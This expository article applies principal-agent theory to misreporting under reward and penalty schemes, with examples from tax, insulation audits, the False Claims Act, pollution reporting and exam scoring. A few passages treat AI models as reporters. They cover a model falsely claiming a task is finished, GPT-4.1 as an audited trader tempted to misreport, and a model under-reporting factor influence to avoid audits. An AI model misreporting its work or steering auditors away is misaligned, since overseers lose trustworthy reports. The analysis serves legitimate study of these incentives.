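# How unequal rewards and penalties create incentives to misreport success and failure

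## When a reward scheme makes a false report pay

Many rewards depend on a report by whoever stands to earn them. Taxpayers declare their own income, builders sign off their own work, and an AI model writes the message telling the user whether it finished a programming task or gave up. People who pay or grade based on such reports usually learn the truth late, in part or never, so misreporting can earn more than honesty. Economists study this problem in principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party acts for another who cannot see everything it does, and in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to reveal what they know.

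The *principal* sets the rewards and penalties and receives the report. The *reporter* is the person, firm or AI model that makes the report. Economists call the reporter the "agent", but in AI that word usually means a model that acts with tools. The *outcome* is what happened, and the *report* is the reporter's account of it.

### A contractor who certifies the work

A British installer of windows or boilers who joins an approved scheme can certify that a job meets building standards, so no council or private inspector has to check it. The reason, according to the government guidance page *Competent person schemes*, is that customers save the inspection fee. The scheme's operator assesses installers before admitting them and inspects them every year for the first two years. The customer receives a certificate within eight weeks, according to another government page, *Building regulations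 approval*, and can use it as evidence of compliance when selling the house. The installer is the reporter here, and the public authority that accepts the certificate is the principal.

An installer who knowingly leaves out a ventilator and certifies the job anyway commits *falsification*, which means knowing the outcome and reporting a different one. *Shading* means stating a belief, forecast or confidence that differs from the one held. For example, an installer who has sealed a wall and cannot see behind the plaster might think the seal 70 per cent likely to hold, but write "certain to hold" because certainty pays better. That is a misreport even if the seal holds. Someone who falsifies bets only on escaping detection, while someone who shades also bets on the outcome, so they respond to different features of a payment scheme. The arithmetic that follows is for falsification.

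### The honesty condition

A reporter who knows that the task failed can admit it, or claim success and hope not to be caught. An admitted failure is a true report that the task failed or remains incomplete, and its payoff is *a*. The *reward gap*, G, is the payoff of an accepted report of success minus *a*. The *extra sanction*, X, is *a* minus the payoff of a caught false report. The last two columns give the payoffs for two schemes, one with +1 for success and −10 for failure and the other with +10 and −1. X is 9 in both.

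| Outcome | Report | Payoff | +1/−10 | +10/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | a + G | +1 | +10 |
| Failure | Failure (admitted) | a | −10 | −1 |
| Failure | Success, not caught | a + G | +1 | +10 |
| Failure | Success, caught | a − X | −19 | −10 |

Let q be the *detection probability*, the chance that a check exposes a false report of success. The lie then pays (1 − q)(a + G) + q(a − X) on average, which simplifies to a + (1 − q)G − qX. Honesty pays a. Subtracting one from the other removes a altogether, and the lie pays when

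(1 − q)G > qX.

Rearranged, honesty needs q to be at least G/(G + X).

The +1/−10 scheme has a small reward and a large penalty, and the +10/−1 scheme has the reverse, but the gap between reward and penalty is 11 in both. With X at 9, both therefore need a detection probability q of at least 11/20, or 0.55, to remove the gain from lying. At q = 0.5, a liar averages −9 under +1/−10, against −10 for admitting failure, and 0 under +10/−1, against −1. Lying gains one point under either scheme at that probability, and loses one point under either at q = 0.6. For a reporter who knows the outcome and is risk-neutral (cares only about the average payoff), the incentive to lie depends on the size of the gap, not on how it is split between reward and penalty.

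The same inequality appears in several fields with different notation. Becker (1974) assumes in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time. In the tax model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, a taxpayer hides some income whenever the tax rate exceeds the detection probability times the penalty rate. This is the honesty condition again, with the tax saved as G and the penalty on top of the tax as X. Sandmo shows in *An Evasive Topic* that if the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays at any detection probability below one half.

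Realistic audit rates are well under one in ten, so critics have objected that the model predicts nearly everyone will evade tax. Sandmo replies that taxpayers act on the detection probability they believe in, which surveys suggest may be much higher than the true one. Sandmo also notes that employers report wages directly to the tax office, so q is close to 1 for many people, and that a bad conscience discourages lying as an extra penalty would. This last point matters most for interpreting the formula. The formula measures how strong the temptation to lie is, but people respond to that temptation differently.

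Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, derive the same condition with one more term, the cost of composing the false report compared with the true one. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a trader who proposes deals and a risk manager who audits 30 per cent of them. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the formula requires at least a third of false reports to be detected to remove the incentive to misreport. A gain of 2 and a loss of 1 raises that to two thirds, and a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 lowers it to a fifth. If audits expose every false report they check, the audit rate is too low in the first two settings and high enough in the third. The rate of failed audits barely changed, at 20, 20 and 17 per cent. Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as a sign that audits restrain the trader even when it is tempted to misreport, but the result is equally consistent with GPT-4.1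 responding little to the stakes in its prompt.

### When being caught costs nothing extra

If X is zero, the condition becomes q ≥ G/G = 1. Unless detection is certain, lying earns (1 − q)G more on average than honestly reporting failure, because a liar who is caught gets the same reward as an honest reporter. This scheme is easy to create by accident. A grader does so by giving zero both for unfinished work and for a false claim that the work is finished.

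Something close to it may have operated in British home insulation. Under the Energy Company Obligation, energy suppliers pay for improvements in low-income homes, and the price a retrofit business can charge depends on the annual savings the project generates. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examined the scheme in *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025). Certification bodies had to audit between 3 and 7 per cent of each installer's external wall jobs and between 4 and 10 per cent of the internal ones. The Office thought it possible that installers did better commercially by repairing the few jobs an auditor visited than by meeting the standard on all of them. An installer who does this pays, when caught, roughly what doing the job properly would have cost, and X is about zero.

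Rearranging the condition gives X ≥ G(1 − q)/q. Even if every audit exposes every false certificate, the extra sanction must be about 32 times the gap at an audit rate of 3 per cent, and about 13 times at 7 per cent. The installers faced sanctions that were mild by comparison. Certification bodies suspended 38 of the worst performers and had reinstated 21 by September 2025, after those firms repaired the faults found in the first audits.

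After later audits, officials estimated that 98 per cent of the external wall jobs had major faults. These faults don't necessarily indicate lying, since the organisations involved also blamed poor skills and confusion about which standards applied. The regulator's estimate of suspected falsified claims is much smaller, at between 5,600 and 16,500 homes, and the National Audit Office considers the overall level of fraud unknown.

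A scheme can even penalize an admitted fault more than a discovered one. If an installer who admits a fault loses the contract, while one whose fault an auditor discovers may repair it and keep the fee, then lying pays even when the auditor is certain to find the fault.

American law on false claims takes the opposite approach. The Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act* (2011) recounts that Congress passed the act in 1863 because it worried about suppliers defrauding the Union Army. Anyone who knowingly submitted a false claim owed double the government's damages plus $2,000, and amendments in 1986 raised the damages to triple. If a contractor bills for work never done, the damages equal the payment G. A contractor caught under the triple rule has received G and owes 3G, so X is 2G and the required detection probability is one third, compared with one half under the double rule. These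 figures leave out the fixed penalty for each claim, which the U.S. Code (2010) puts at $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. For small claims, that penalty is most of what the contractor owes. On a false bill of $1,000, a $5,000 penalty lowers the required detection probability to one eighth.

So far q has been treated as fixed, but the reporter can often change it. Some British installers could lower their audit rate by spreading their certification over several bodies, so that each body had little history on them. The content of a report can also affect what gets checked. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that must report how much each factor influenced its answer, for example in a hiring decision. If auditors divide their budget in proportion to the importance the model claims for each factor, the model's best strategy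 is to report that no factor mattered, because that report attracts no checks. A bonus for every factor reported removes the incentive to leave factors out, but the model then gains by exaggerating the importance of factors that had no influence.

Checking higher claims more often does not necessarily remove the incentive to exaggerate either. In the *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) experiment, participants drew a number up to 6 and reported it in private. They knew that one randomly chosen winner would receive fifteen times the number they reported. Higher reports were checked more often, and bigger exaggerations were more likely to be punished, but a risk-neutral participant would still have earned most by always reporting a 6.

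### When the split between reward and penalty matters

The +1/−10 and +10/−1 schemes are equivalent only under assumptions that often fail. They differ, for example, when the reporter can *abstain*, which here means filing no report and receiving 0. Under +1/−10, a contractor who knows the job failed would much rather abstain than admit it and lose 10. Compared with abstaining, lying gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 19 if it is detected, so a detection probability of 0.05 is enough to deter it. Under +10/−1, lying gains 10 or loses 10, so deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.5. The +1/−10 scheme produces fewer lies in this case, but the principal doesn't hear about the failures.

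The two schemes also stop being equivalent when the outcome is uncertain. A contractor may be unsure whether the seal will hold and have the option of leaving the question to an inspector for 0 points. The contractor should then vouch for the seal only when more than 91 per cent confident under +1/−10, but whenever more than 9 per cent confident under +10/−1.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Becker shows that raising the punishment by a given percentage deters a risk-neutral offender as much as raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage, and deters a risk-averse offender more. Later writers, as FindLaw summarises them, measure gains and fines against the offender's existing income, which makes the split between reward and penalty matter. Suppose a reporter owns 20 and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a standard way to model caution. With X still at 9, a caught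 lie leaves this reporter with 1 under +1/−10, and a detection probability of about 0.24 keeps them honest. Under +10/−1, a caught lie leaves them with 10, and the probability needed is about 0.42. The figure for a risk-neutral reporter was 0.55 under both schemes. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can separate the two schemes further.

This holds for all-or-nothing lies. When reporters can choose the size of the lie, as taxpayers can, caution affects how much they hide. It does not affect whether hiding anything is worthwhile, at least in the model Sandmo describes.

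Because the principal can only penalize so much, a heavy penalty for admitted failure leaves less room for an extra penalty for lying. Suppose nobody can score below −10. Under +1/−10, an admitted failure already scores −10, so X is zero and lying has the higher expected score unless detection is certain. Under +10/−1, X can be as high as 9, and the required probability of detection stays at 0.55.

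Rasmusen's *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (2005) gives an example about effort in which a similar limit raises a firm's costs. An executive will work hard only if the wage after a high profit exceeds the wage after a low one by at least 25. Paying 55 after a high profit and imposing a fine of 345 after a low one meets that condition and costs the firm 15 on average. But an executive with no wealth cannot pay a fine, so the firm has to offer 25 and 0 instead, at an average cost of 22.5. Deposits are one way round the problem, and Rasmusen mentions that the builders of San Francisco's BART subway had to post performance bonds of 100 per cent. Without a deposit, a reporter may leave to avoid the penalty. TrustMark, which runs the quality scheme for British retrofits, told the National Audit Office of a risk that some directors would close their firms and start new ones to escape the repair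 bills.

Evidence on how people and AI models respond to these incentives comes from several sources with different strengths. Laboratory experiments can set G, q and X exactly, but the stakes are usually small. Records from schools, firms and governments show how people behave when their livelihoods depend on the report, but researchers have to estimate how many lies went undetected. Researchers can also run an AI model on the same task under different scoring rules and compare its final report with the log of what it did, though a result for one model may not hold for another.

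## Theory: reports of outcomes the reporter already knows

A principal who can choose the payoffs has to make honest reporting worthwhile and usually has to motivate the reporter to do the work as well. Every check also costs money. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, mostly for reporters who know exactly what happened and only have to decide what to say.

### The revelation principle

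Under the *revelation principle*, which the economist Roger Myerson put in a general form in 1982, whatever a principal can achieve with any scheme for collecting information, such as a questionnaire, an auction or rounds of negotiation, it can also achieve with one in which reporters tell the truth. A designer can therefore ignore most of the variety among schemes. Suppose a head office cuts every budget request by a fifth. Its departments want exactly what they need, so they inflate their requests by a quarter to offset the cut. If head office instead promised to pay requests in full, it would get true figures and the same budgets. The general argument is similar. The principal works out what each reporter would do under a given scheme, then promises to do it for them once they have told the truth. A lie would only make the principal act on the wrong instructions, so nobody gains from one.

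This argument assumes that every reporter can tell any lie without effort or expense. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, recount that Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont noticed in 1986 that it fails when reports need evidence that only some reporters can produce. Suppose a firm wants to approve competent and expert welders and turn away novices. A novice can pass for competent but not for expert, and a competent welder can pass for an expert. If the firm approves everyone who claims to be competent, the novices get in. If it approves only people who claim to be experts, competent welders will make that claim and novices can't, so the firm approves exactly the welders it wants, which no scheme with truthful reports can achieve.

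The difficulty of lying has a similar effect, since one reporter may find it easier to lie than another. Perez-Richet and Skreta preserve the revelation principle by splitting the report into a private message, which takes no effort to send, and a document, which is hard to fake. A job applicant, for example, lists a degree on a CV and later shows a certificate. The applicant can tell the principal the truth in the message, and the principal then recommends which document to submit. The principle still holds for the message, but even the best available scheme may recommend submitting a falsified document.

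### Which reports to audit

Honest reports are easiest to get when a check always reveals the truth. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies an investor and a business owner, where only the owner can see the owner's income. The investor can learn the true income by checking, but checking uses up resources. Before the income arrives, the two agree on which incomes the investor will check and how much the owner will pay in each case.

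The contract must require the same payment, say 60, for every report that avoids verification, because the owner would otherwise choose whichever of those reports had the lowest payment. An owner who wants to pay less than 60 must undergo verification. An owner with an income of 90 gains nothing by claiming 40, because verification would reveal the 90. An owner who really has 40 will ask for verification as long as the reduced payment plus the cost of verification is less than 60.

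Townsend finds that the best contract requires verification only when income falls below some threshold. A cautious owner most needs relief from the fixed payment when income is low, so verification is worth its cost in those cases. This contract resembles a loan with bankruptcy, and Townsend offers the result as an explanation of why closely held firms issue ordinary debt. The result also fits insurance policies with a deductible, where small losses lead to no claim and no inspection.

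The same reasoning applies in other settings if "low" means "profitable for the reporter". A borrower gains by reporting bad news, but a builder gains by reporting good news, so the builder's claims of success need checking. Townsend's contract checks every profitable report, which sets the detection probability q at 1 and makes an extra sanction unnecessary. Checking every report is expensive, and fewer audits can be enough. If a lie saves the owner 25 and costs an extra 75 on exposure, auditing one low report in four satisfies the honesty condition. Townsend shows that random verification can leave both parties better off, and concedes that this is a serious criticism of the simpler contract.

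The scheme also relies on a promise to audit that the principal has reason to break. If the scheme works, every low report is true, so each audit costs money only to confirm what the principal already believes. A principal who can back out will want to skip the audit, and a reporter who expects that will lie. Suppose an audit costs 10 and exposing a false report recovers 50. A principal who isn't committed to auditing will then do so only if at least one in five low reports is false, so some lying has to persist for the audits to continue. *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification* (Crescenzi, 2013) treats full commitment and no commitment as separate problems. In practice, a principal can commit to auditing by hiring auditors under a fixed contract or by accepting a legal duty to inspect.

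### Paying for figures that can be falsified

In other settings the principal sees a figure without any audit, but the reporter can pay to distort it. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study a risk-averse party with an uncertain income, such as a farmer, and a risk-neutral party who can insure it, such as a landlord. Under full insurance, the farmer would hand over every pound above a guaranteed income. Hiding a pound of harvest would then save the farmer a pound, so the farmer would hide it if doing so cost 30p. To prevent this, the payment must rise by no more than 30p for each extra pound of harvest.

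This is roughly what Lacker and Weinberg find. The best contract that leaves the farmer no reason to falsify pays a constant amount over the poorer outcomes and an amount that rises less than one for one over the better ones. The farmer stays honest but carries more risk than either party would like. They also find that the best contract overall may involve falsification, though not at the very highest outcomes. Perez-Richet and Skreta report that the best contracts also involve distorted reports in two later models, one by Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare in 1995 and the other by Keith Crocker and John Morgan in 1998.

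A small calculation shows why a principal might put up with this when pay also has to motivate work. Let pay rise by b for each unit of reported output. The reporter produces e units at a personal cost of e²/2 and adds m invented units at a cost of km²/2, where a higher k means that falsifying is harder. Each activity continues until its marginal cost reaches b, so e = b and m = b/k. The principal can adjust a fixed salary to cover the reporter's costs, and therefore wants the b that maximizes

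e − e²/2 − km²/2,

which is b = k/(k + 1). With k = 4, the best rate is 0.8. The reporter produces 0.8 units, invents 0.2, and the arrangement yields a net gain of 0.4. At the full rate of 1 the gain is 0.375, because the reporter wastes more effort on inventing output. At a rate of zero the reports are perfectly honest and nobody produces anything. The best rate is flatter than it would be without falsification and still leaves some falsification in place.

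In this calculation, a principal who knows k isn't deceived, because they can subtract 0.2 from every report. But the principal can't make this correction accurately when k differs between reporters and they can't tell the reporters apart. At the same rate of 0.8, a reporter with k = 1 invents 0.8 units and one who would never falsify invents none. Deducting the same amount from every report then underpays the honest reporter and overpays the skilled falsifier.

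### Effort against honesty

Many reports are all or nothing: the job succeeded or it failed. Suppose effort costs the reporter c and raises the chance of success by d. If reports are honest, effort raises expected pay by dG, so the reporter works only if the reward gap G is at least c/d. Honesty sets a limit in the other direction. The honesty condition, solved for the gap, requires G to be at most qX/(1 − q), where X is the extra sanction for a lie that a check exposes. A principal can have both only if

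c/d ≤ qX/(1 − q).

If c = 2 and d = 0.4, the gap G must be at least 5 to induce effort. With a detection probability of 0.2 and an extra sanction of 10, it must be at most 2.5 to keep reports honest, so no G achieves both. The principal can raise the upper limit to exactly 5 by doubling the extra sanction to 20 or by raising the detection probability to one third. A lower c or a higher d would also help. If c fell to 1, a gap of 2.5 would induce effort and keep reports honest.

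The table gives pay levels for five schemes, each of which pays zero for a caught lie. A reporter who is indifferent between options is assumed to work and tell the truth.

| Scheme | q | Accepted success | Admitted failure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 10 | Honest, no effort |
| Gap of 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 10 | No effort, lies after failure |
| Gap of 5, larger sanction | 0.2 | 25 | 20 | Works, honest |
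| Gap of 5, more checks | 1/3 | 15 | 10 | Works, honest |
| Gap of 15 | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | Works, lies after failure |

In the second row, a principal who assumes honest reports would calculate that a gap of 5 is just enough to induce effort. But a reporter who plans to lie after a failure expects 0.8 × 15 = 12 from the lie, so success is worth only 3 more than failure. Effort then raises the expected reward by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 but costs 2, so the reporter makes no effort and lies after a failure.

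MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, analyse combined plans of this kind, which they call "guile" after the economist Oliver Williamson. They show that a contract can make honest reporting the better choice for everyone who did the agreed work and still fail, because the reporter can change the work and the report together. Their example is Volkswagen, which installed software to cheat emissions tests and then advertised its diesel cars as green.

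The two repairs in the table, a larger sanction for lying and more frequent checks, differ in cost. If the reporter has no wealth and pay cannot go below zero, the principal can increase the sanction only by raising pay for everyone who doesn't lie. If effort brings the chance of success to 70 per cent, the larger sanction costs the principal 23.5 in average pay, and more frequent checks cost 13.5. If only claims of success need checking, more frequent checks add about 0.09 audits per job, so they are cheaper than the larger sanction unless an audit costs more than about 107.

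The possibility of bribery also seems to weaken Becker's argument for rare checks and heavy penalties. Townsend's model has no independent auditors, so it leaves bribery out. A lying reporter who faced a real auditor would pay a bribe of up to the difference between the payoff from an accepted report of success and the payoff from a caught lie. That difference is 25 with the larger sanction and 15 with more frequent checks. However, more frequent checks also give a corrupt auditor more chances to take bribes.

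### What to charge for an admission

The third and fifth rows of the table have the same pay for success, pay for a caught lie and detection probability, and they produce the same effort. They differ only in the pay for an admitted failure, which is 20 in one and 10 in the other, and that difference determines whether the reports are true. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, prove a general version of this for law enforcement. A system with self-reporting can produce the same behaviour as any system without it, using fewer inspections.

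Suppose an authority examines one firm in ten and fines violators 1,000. A firm that violates the rules and stays silent expects to pay 100. The authority now offers to charge 100 to any firm that reports its own violation, and changes nothing else. Reporting costs no more than staying silent, so violators report, and a charge of 99 would make reporting strictly cheaper.

The discount gives firms almost no extra reason to break the rules. A firm deciding whether to violate compares its gain with what it expects to pay, and at a charge of 100 it violates if the gain is at least 100, with or without self-reporting. Lowering the charge to 99 changes the decision only for firms with a gain between 99 and 100. In the terms used earlier, a charge of 100 means that G is 100 and X is 900, so the honesty condition requires a detection probability of exactly one tenth.

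The authority saves money because it doesn't need to examine firms that have confessed. If 300 of 1,000 firms violate, it carries out 70 examinations instead of 100. Confessing also lets violators pay a fixed charge instead of risking a larger penalty, which helps them if they dislike risk. Such firms would pay somewhat more than 100 to avoid that risk, so the authority could raise the charge without losing their reports.

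When violations vary in size, a firm might admit to a small spill to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell propose examining firms less often the more they admit. Their formula for the chance of examination divides the saving from under-reporting by the extra sanction for it. Suppose the largest possible sanction is 1,000, and the charges are 100 for reporting a large spill and 40 for a small one. A firm that reports nothing then faces a 10 per cent chance of examination (100/1,000), one that reports a small spill faces about 6 per cent (60/960), and one that reports a large spill faces none.

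This result depends on the cost of collecting charges and the method of enforcement. With self-reporting, the authority collects from every violator instead of one in ten, so in the example it saves money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a payment. When police know about a crime and are looking for the culprit, one confession ends the investigation, so the discount should be largest while the evidence is weak. When officers watch a roadside for bad driving, confessions save almost nothing because the officers have to be there anyway.

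Firms may also know their own risk of detection better than the authority does. A firm that puts this risk at 5 per cent expects to lose 50 by staying silent, so it will not pay 100 to confess. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason why violators keep quiet in practice. Other violators misjudge the risk or don't realize that they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell also think that many real discounts are too small. If confessing halves a fine of 1,000 and the detection rate is 10 per cent, a violator who confesses pays 500 to avoid an expected fine of 100.

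The authority also needs a binding commitment, like the investor in Townsend's model, because it has to keep examining firms after every violator has confessed and only innocent firms remain. Kaplow and Shavell point out in a footnote that if examinations sometimes give wrong results, everyone punished for concealment is innocent. An authority that understood this would find the punishments hard to defend, but violators would stop confessing if it gave them up.

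### Firms that report part of their pollution

A factory can report only part of its pollution. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, models a firm that decides how much to pollute and how much of that pollution to report. The firm pays a fine on reported pollution above a legal limit. If the regulator discovers that the firm reported too little, the firm pays the fine it avoided plus a penalty for under-reporting.

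Suppose a firm would emit 50 tonnes if nobody stopped it, may legally emit 10, and pays 100 for each tonne above that. Cleaning up the first tonne costs 10, the second 20 and so on. The firm cleans up 10 tonnes and emits 40, because cleaning up an eleventh would cost 110, more than the 100 it pays to emit and report that tonne.

The firm decides separately how many of the 40 tonnes to report. Suppose hiding is detected with probability 0.2, and the first hidden tonne adds 40 to the penalty, the second adds 80, and so on. Each hidden tonne saves the firm an expected 80 in fines. The tenth adds 400 to the penalty, which is also 80 in expectation, so the firm hides 10 tonnes and reports 30.

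If the regulator raises the detection probability to one third, the firm hides only 5 tonnes but still emits 40, so better enforcement makes the reports more accurate without reducing pollution. If the regulator instead raises the fine to 150 per tonne, emissions fall to 35 tonnes, but the firm hides 15 tonnes instead of 10. Harford describes this as a trade-off between discouraging pollution and getting honest reports of it, and suggests that heavier penalties for under-reporting might ease it.

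Enforcement does not affect how much a firm pollutes as long as the fine is the same for every tonne and the firm reports at least some of its excess. At a detection probability of 0.05, the firm in the example would report exactly the legal 10 tonnes. The fine on reported pollution would then no longer affect its decision, and it would clean up only about 7 tonnes. When fines rise more than in proportion to the violation, better enforcement usually reduces pollution. But Harford finds that if the chance of detection rises steeply with the amount hidden, harsher penalties for under-reporting can lead a firm to pollute more.

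Harford set out to explain why some American firms reported their own violations of water pollution rules. One suggested explanation was that falsifying records carried a far greater penalty than the violation. The statutes he cites don't obviously support this. They allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for violating a standard and up to $10,000 for falsifying records, with prison possible for both. But the falsification penalty was added to the violation penalty, so a firm that lied still risked greater punishment.

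### The case for weak incentives

Honest reporting is one of several things a principal may want but cannot easily measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. MacLeod and Tan summarize the result as saying that the best contract may have to reward an informative measure less to protect other aspects of performance. The usual example is speed and quality, because anyone can see when a project finished but few can judge how good it is.

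Suppose an inspector is willing to work eight hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how to split them between finishing reports and getting them right. Even a small bonus per report would lead the inspector to spend all eight hours finishing reports. Without the bonus, the inspector has no reason to refuse a request to spend half the day on accuracy. A manager might therefore do better with no bonus, even though the number of reports is evidence of how hard the inspector worked.

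Some rewards produce activity that has no value. MacLeod and Tan retell the story of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that paid its typists by the keystroke until it found one hitting the same key repeatedly during her lunch break. They distinguish this from guile because the typist was responding to the reward she had been offered. She would have shown guile only if she had also lied about how she spent her time.

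The argument for weak incentives depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without strong ones. In the earlier example, a gap of 2.5 keeps reports honest, but a reporter whose effort cost c is 2 then does no work. Reducing the gap makes sense if the reporter gets some satisfaction from the work, so that c is small, or if the principal loses more from a false report than from a failed job. Otherwise the principal needs better checks on reports.

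### Tests and reports that allow for manipulation

When better checks aren't available, a principal can sometimes plan for manipulation. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a regulator who approves or rejects a product based on a test that the maker can secretly manipulate at a cost. The main example is vehicle emissions. The best test sets a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about and relies on some makers of good products cheating to meet it.

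Suppose approval is worth 1 to the maker and inflating a test score by one point costs 0.1. If the pass mark equals the true standard, the maker of any car that falls short by less than 10 points will cheat and pass. If the regulator sets the pass mark 10 points higher, a car below the true standard needs more than 10 extra points to pass, which cost more than approval is worth. Makers whose cars fall between the true standard and the pass mark still gain by cheating, so they do. The regulator then approves only the cars that meet the true standard, and approves all of them. The same logic applies to the competent welders who claim to be experts.

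The regulator can achieve this perfect result only if cheating is fairly expensive. If it is cheaper, the regulator cannot raise the pass mark far enough, and has to approve some bad products at random so that their makers don't bother to cheat. If it is cheaper still, some good products must fail as well. When cheating costs nothing, the test is informative only if the regulator has a way to detect cheating. The regulator also has to know how much cheating costs. Perez-Richet and Skreta contrast their model with work by Alex Frankel, Navin Kartik and Ian Ball, in which makers differ in a talent for gaming that only they know about, and results are less informative about quality because they also reflect that talent.

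Povel and Strobl (2022), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, reach a similar conclusion for company accounts. In their model a manager may or may not work hard, and an early report on the firm's prospects is sometimes wrong. The manager can turn a bad report into a good one at a personal cost. Shareholders can make this manipulation as difficult as they like at no cost to themselves, but under some conditions they do better by leaving it possible.

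Suppose a manager who works hard produces a high cash flow 70 per cent of the time, an idle manager does so 30 per cent of the time, and an early report on the cash flow is right 75 per cent of the time. The manager earns a bonus of 10 only if both the report and the eventual cash flow are good. After a bad report, the hard worker still has a 44 per cent chance of a high cash flow, and the idle manager has a 12.5 per cent chance. Changing the report to a good one is therefore worth 4.4 to the hard worker and 1.25 to the idle manager. If changing it costs 2, only the hard worker does so. Hard workers then show a good report every time, up from 60 per cent of the time, while idle managers still show one 40 per cent of the time, so the manipulated reports are better evidence of effort than honest ones.

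This leaves out the damage that manipulation does to the firm. Povel and Strobl find that shareholders should prevent all manipulation when the damage is large or when effort is very productive. The case for allowing manipulation also depends on a bonus tied to the eventual cash flow. If the principal never learns the true outcome, idle managers gain as much from a false report as hard workers do, so allowing manipulation no longer favors the hard workers.

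### Reporters who dislike lying

The lies discussed so far expose the reporter to expense, trouble or the risk of a penalty, but many people also dislike lying for its own sake. *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs* (Hafalir and Menzies, 2022) adds this dislike to a standard model of hidden effort. The principal asks the worker how hard they worked and pays according to the answer and the result. A false answer also lowers the worker's utility directly.

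If the principal knows that the worker would rather work hard than lie about it, the problem disappears, because the principal can pay a fixed wage to anyone who claims to have worked hard. If the worker's aversion to lying is weaker, the wage has to depend on results, but less than it would for someone with no scruples.

The principal can save a lot if the worker dislikes lying. Suppose a good result follows hard work 70 per cent of the time and idleness 30 per cent of the time. The worker's satisfaction equals the square root of the wage, and hard work reduces it by 2. A worker who lies without discomfort needs a wage of 25 after a good result and nothing after a bad one, which costs the principal 17.5 on average. If lying reduces the worker's satisfaction by 1.5, the model's formulas give wages of about 5.6 and 1.3, and an average of 4.3. If lying reduces it by 2 or more, a fixed wage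 of 4 is enough.

These figures assume that the principal knows the worker's lying cost. Workers have good reason to understate it, because in the model those who seem dishonest can earn more than they need to accept the job. The principal has to pay them extra to keep them working. When lying costs are private and vary, some workers will lie even under the best contract. A fixed wage still works if the principal doesn't know each worker's exact lying cost but is confident that all of them exceed the cost of effort.

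Hafalir and Menzies also consider what happens if incentive pay weakens honesty because workers take it as a sign that the principal doesn't trust them. In their model, the principal has to strengthen incentives in response, because workers who are more willing to lie need a stronger reason to work. The stronger incentives then weaken honesty further. Hafalir and Menzies suggest that something like this happened in banking before the 2008 financial crisis, but this is a conjecture, because the model assumes that incentive pay weakens honesty and does not test it. A principal who accepted the model would still need to know how much people dislike lying and how much that varies from person to person.

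## Theory: reports made under uncertainty

People often have to report an outcome before they know it. A student may half remember an answer, and a factory manager can't be certain how much the plant will produce next year. A wrong forecast may still have been honest, so checking it against the outcome does not reveal whether it was deliberately slanted. The incentive to lie about a known outcome depends on the size of the gap between reward and penalty, but what a self-interested reporter says about an uncertain one depends on the ratio between them.

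### Tests that deduct marks

Some tests deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and a blank earn nothing. A candidate whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)L

points from giving it. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so that fraction is the confidence threshold, t. L is also the odds at which the candidate breaks even. With L = 3, answering pays if the candidate is more than three times as likely to be right as wrong.

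| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Best choice for a candidate who is 60 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | Leave blank |
| 9 | 0.9 | Leave blank |

With no penalty for wrong answers, candidates do best to answer every question, and the examiner can't tell knowledge from guesswork. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a penalty of one third of a point is enough to remove the average gain from guessing.

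An examiner can get the same result by rewarding blanks instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and a blank earns t, answering raises the expected score when p is greater than t. This is the original test in different units, because adding L to every score and then dividing by 1 + L turns 1, 0 and −L into 1, t and 0. A test that deducts 3 points for an error is therefore equivalent to one that gives 0.75 for a blank, at least for risk-neutral candidates, though loss-averse ones may respond differently.

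Multiplying every score by the same number also leaves the threshold unchanged. A test that awards 2 points and deducts 6 has the same threshold as one that awards 1 and deducts 3. The +1/−10 and +10/−1 schemes have the same gap between reward and penalty, so they tempt a liar equally, but their ratios of penalty to reward are very different, so their thresholds are 91 and 9 per cent.

The principal can choose L by comparing the consequences of right and wrong answers. If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a penalty of 9 leads the reporter to answer only when an answer is better for the principal than none. But the principal learns only whether the reporter's confidence is above the threshold. With L = 3, a candidate who is 76 per cent sure gives the same answer as one who is certain.

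### The Soviet bonus reform of 1971

A production target can carry more information than an answer or a blank, because it can take any value. Soviet factories earned bonuses for meeting targets that planners set in consultation with them, so managers had a reason to understate what they could produce. Abolishing targets would have removed that incentive, but planners needed to know in advance roughly how much each factory would deliver. A shortage of one component could halt production elsewhere, and an unexpected surplus was often nearly worthless. Under a reform that began in 1971, planners let factories choose their own targets in order to get better information. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out which target a factory would choose.

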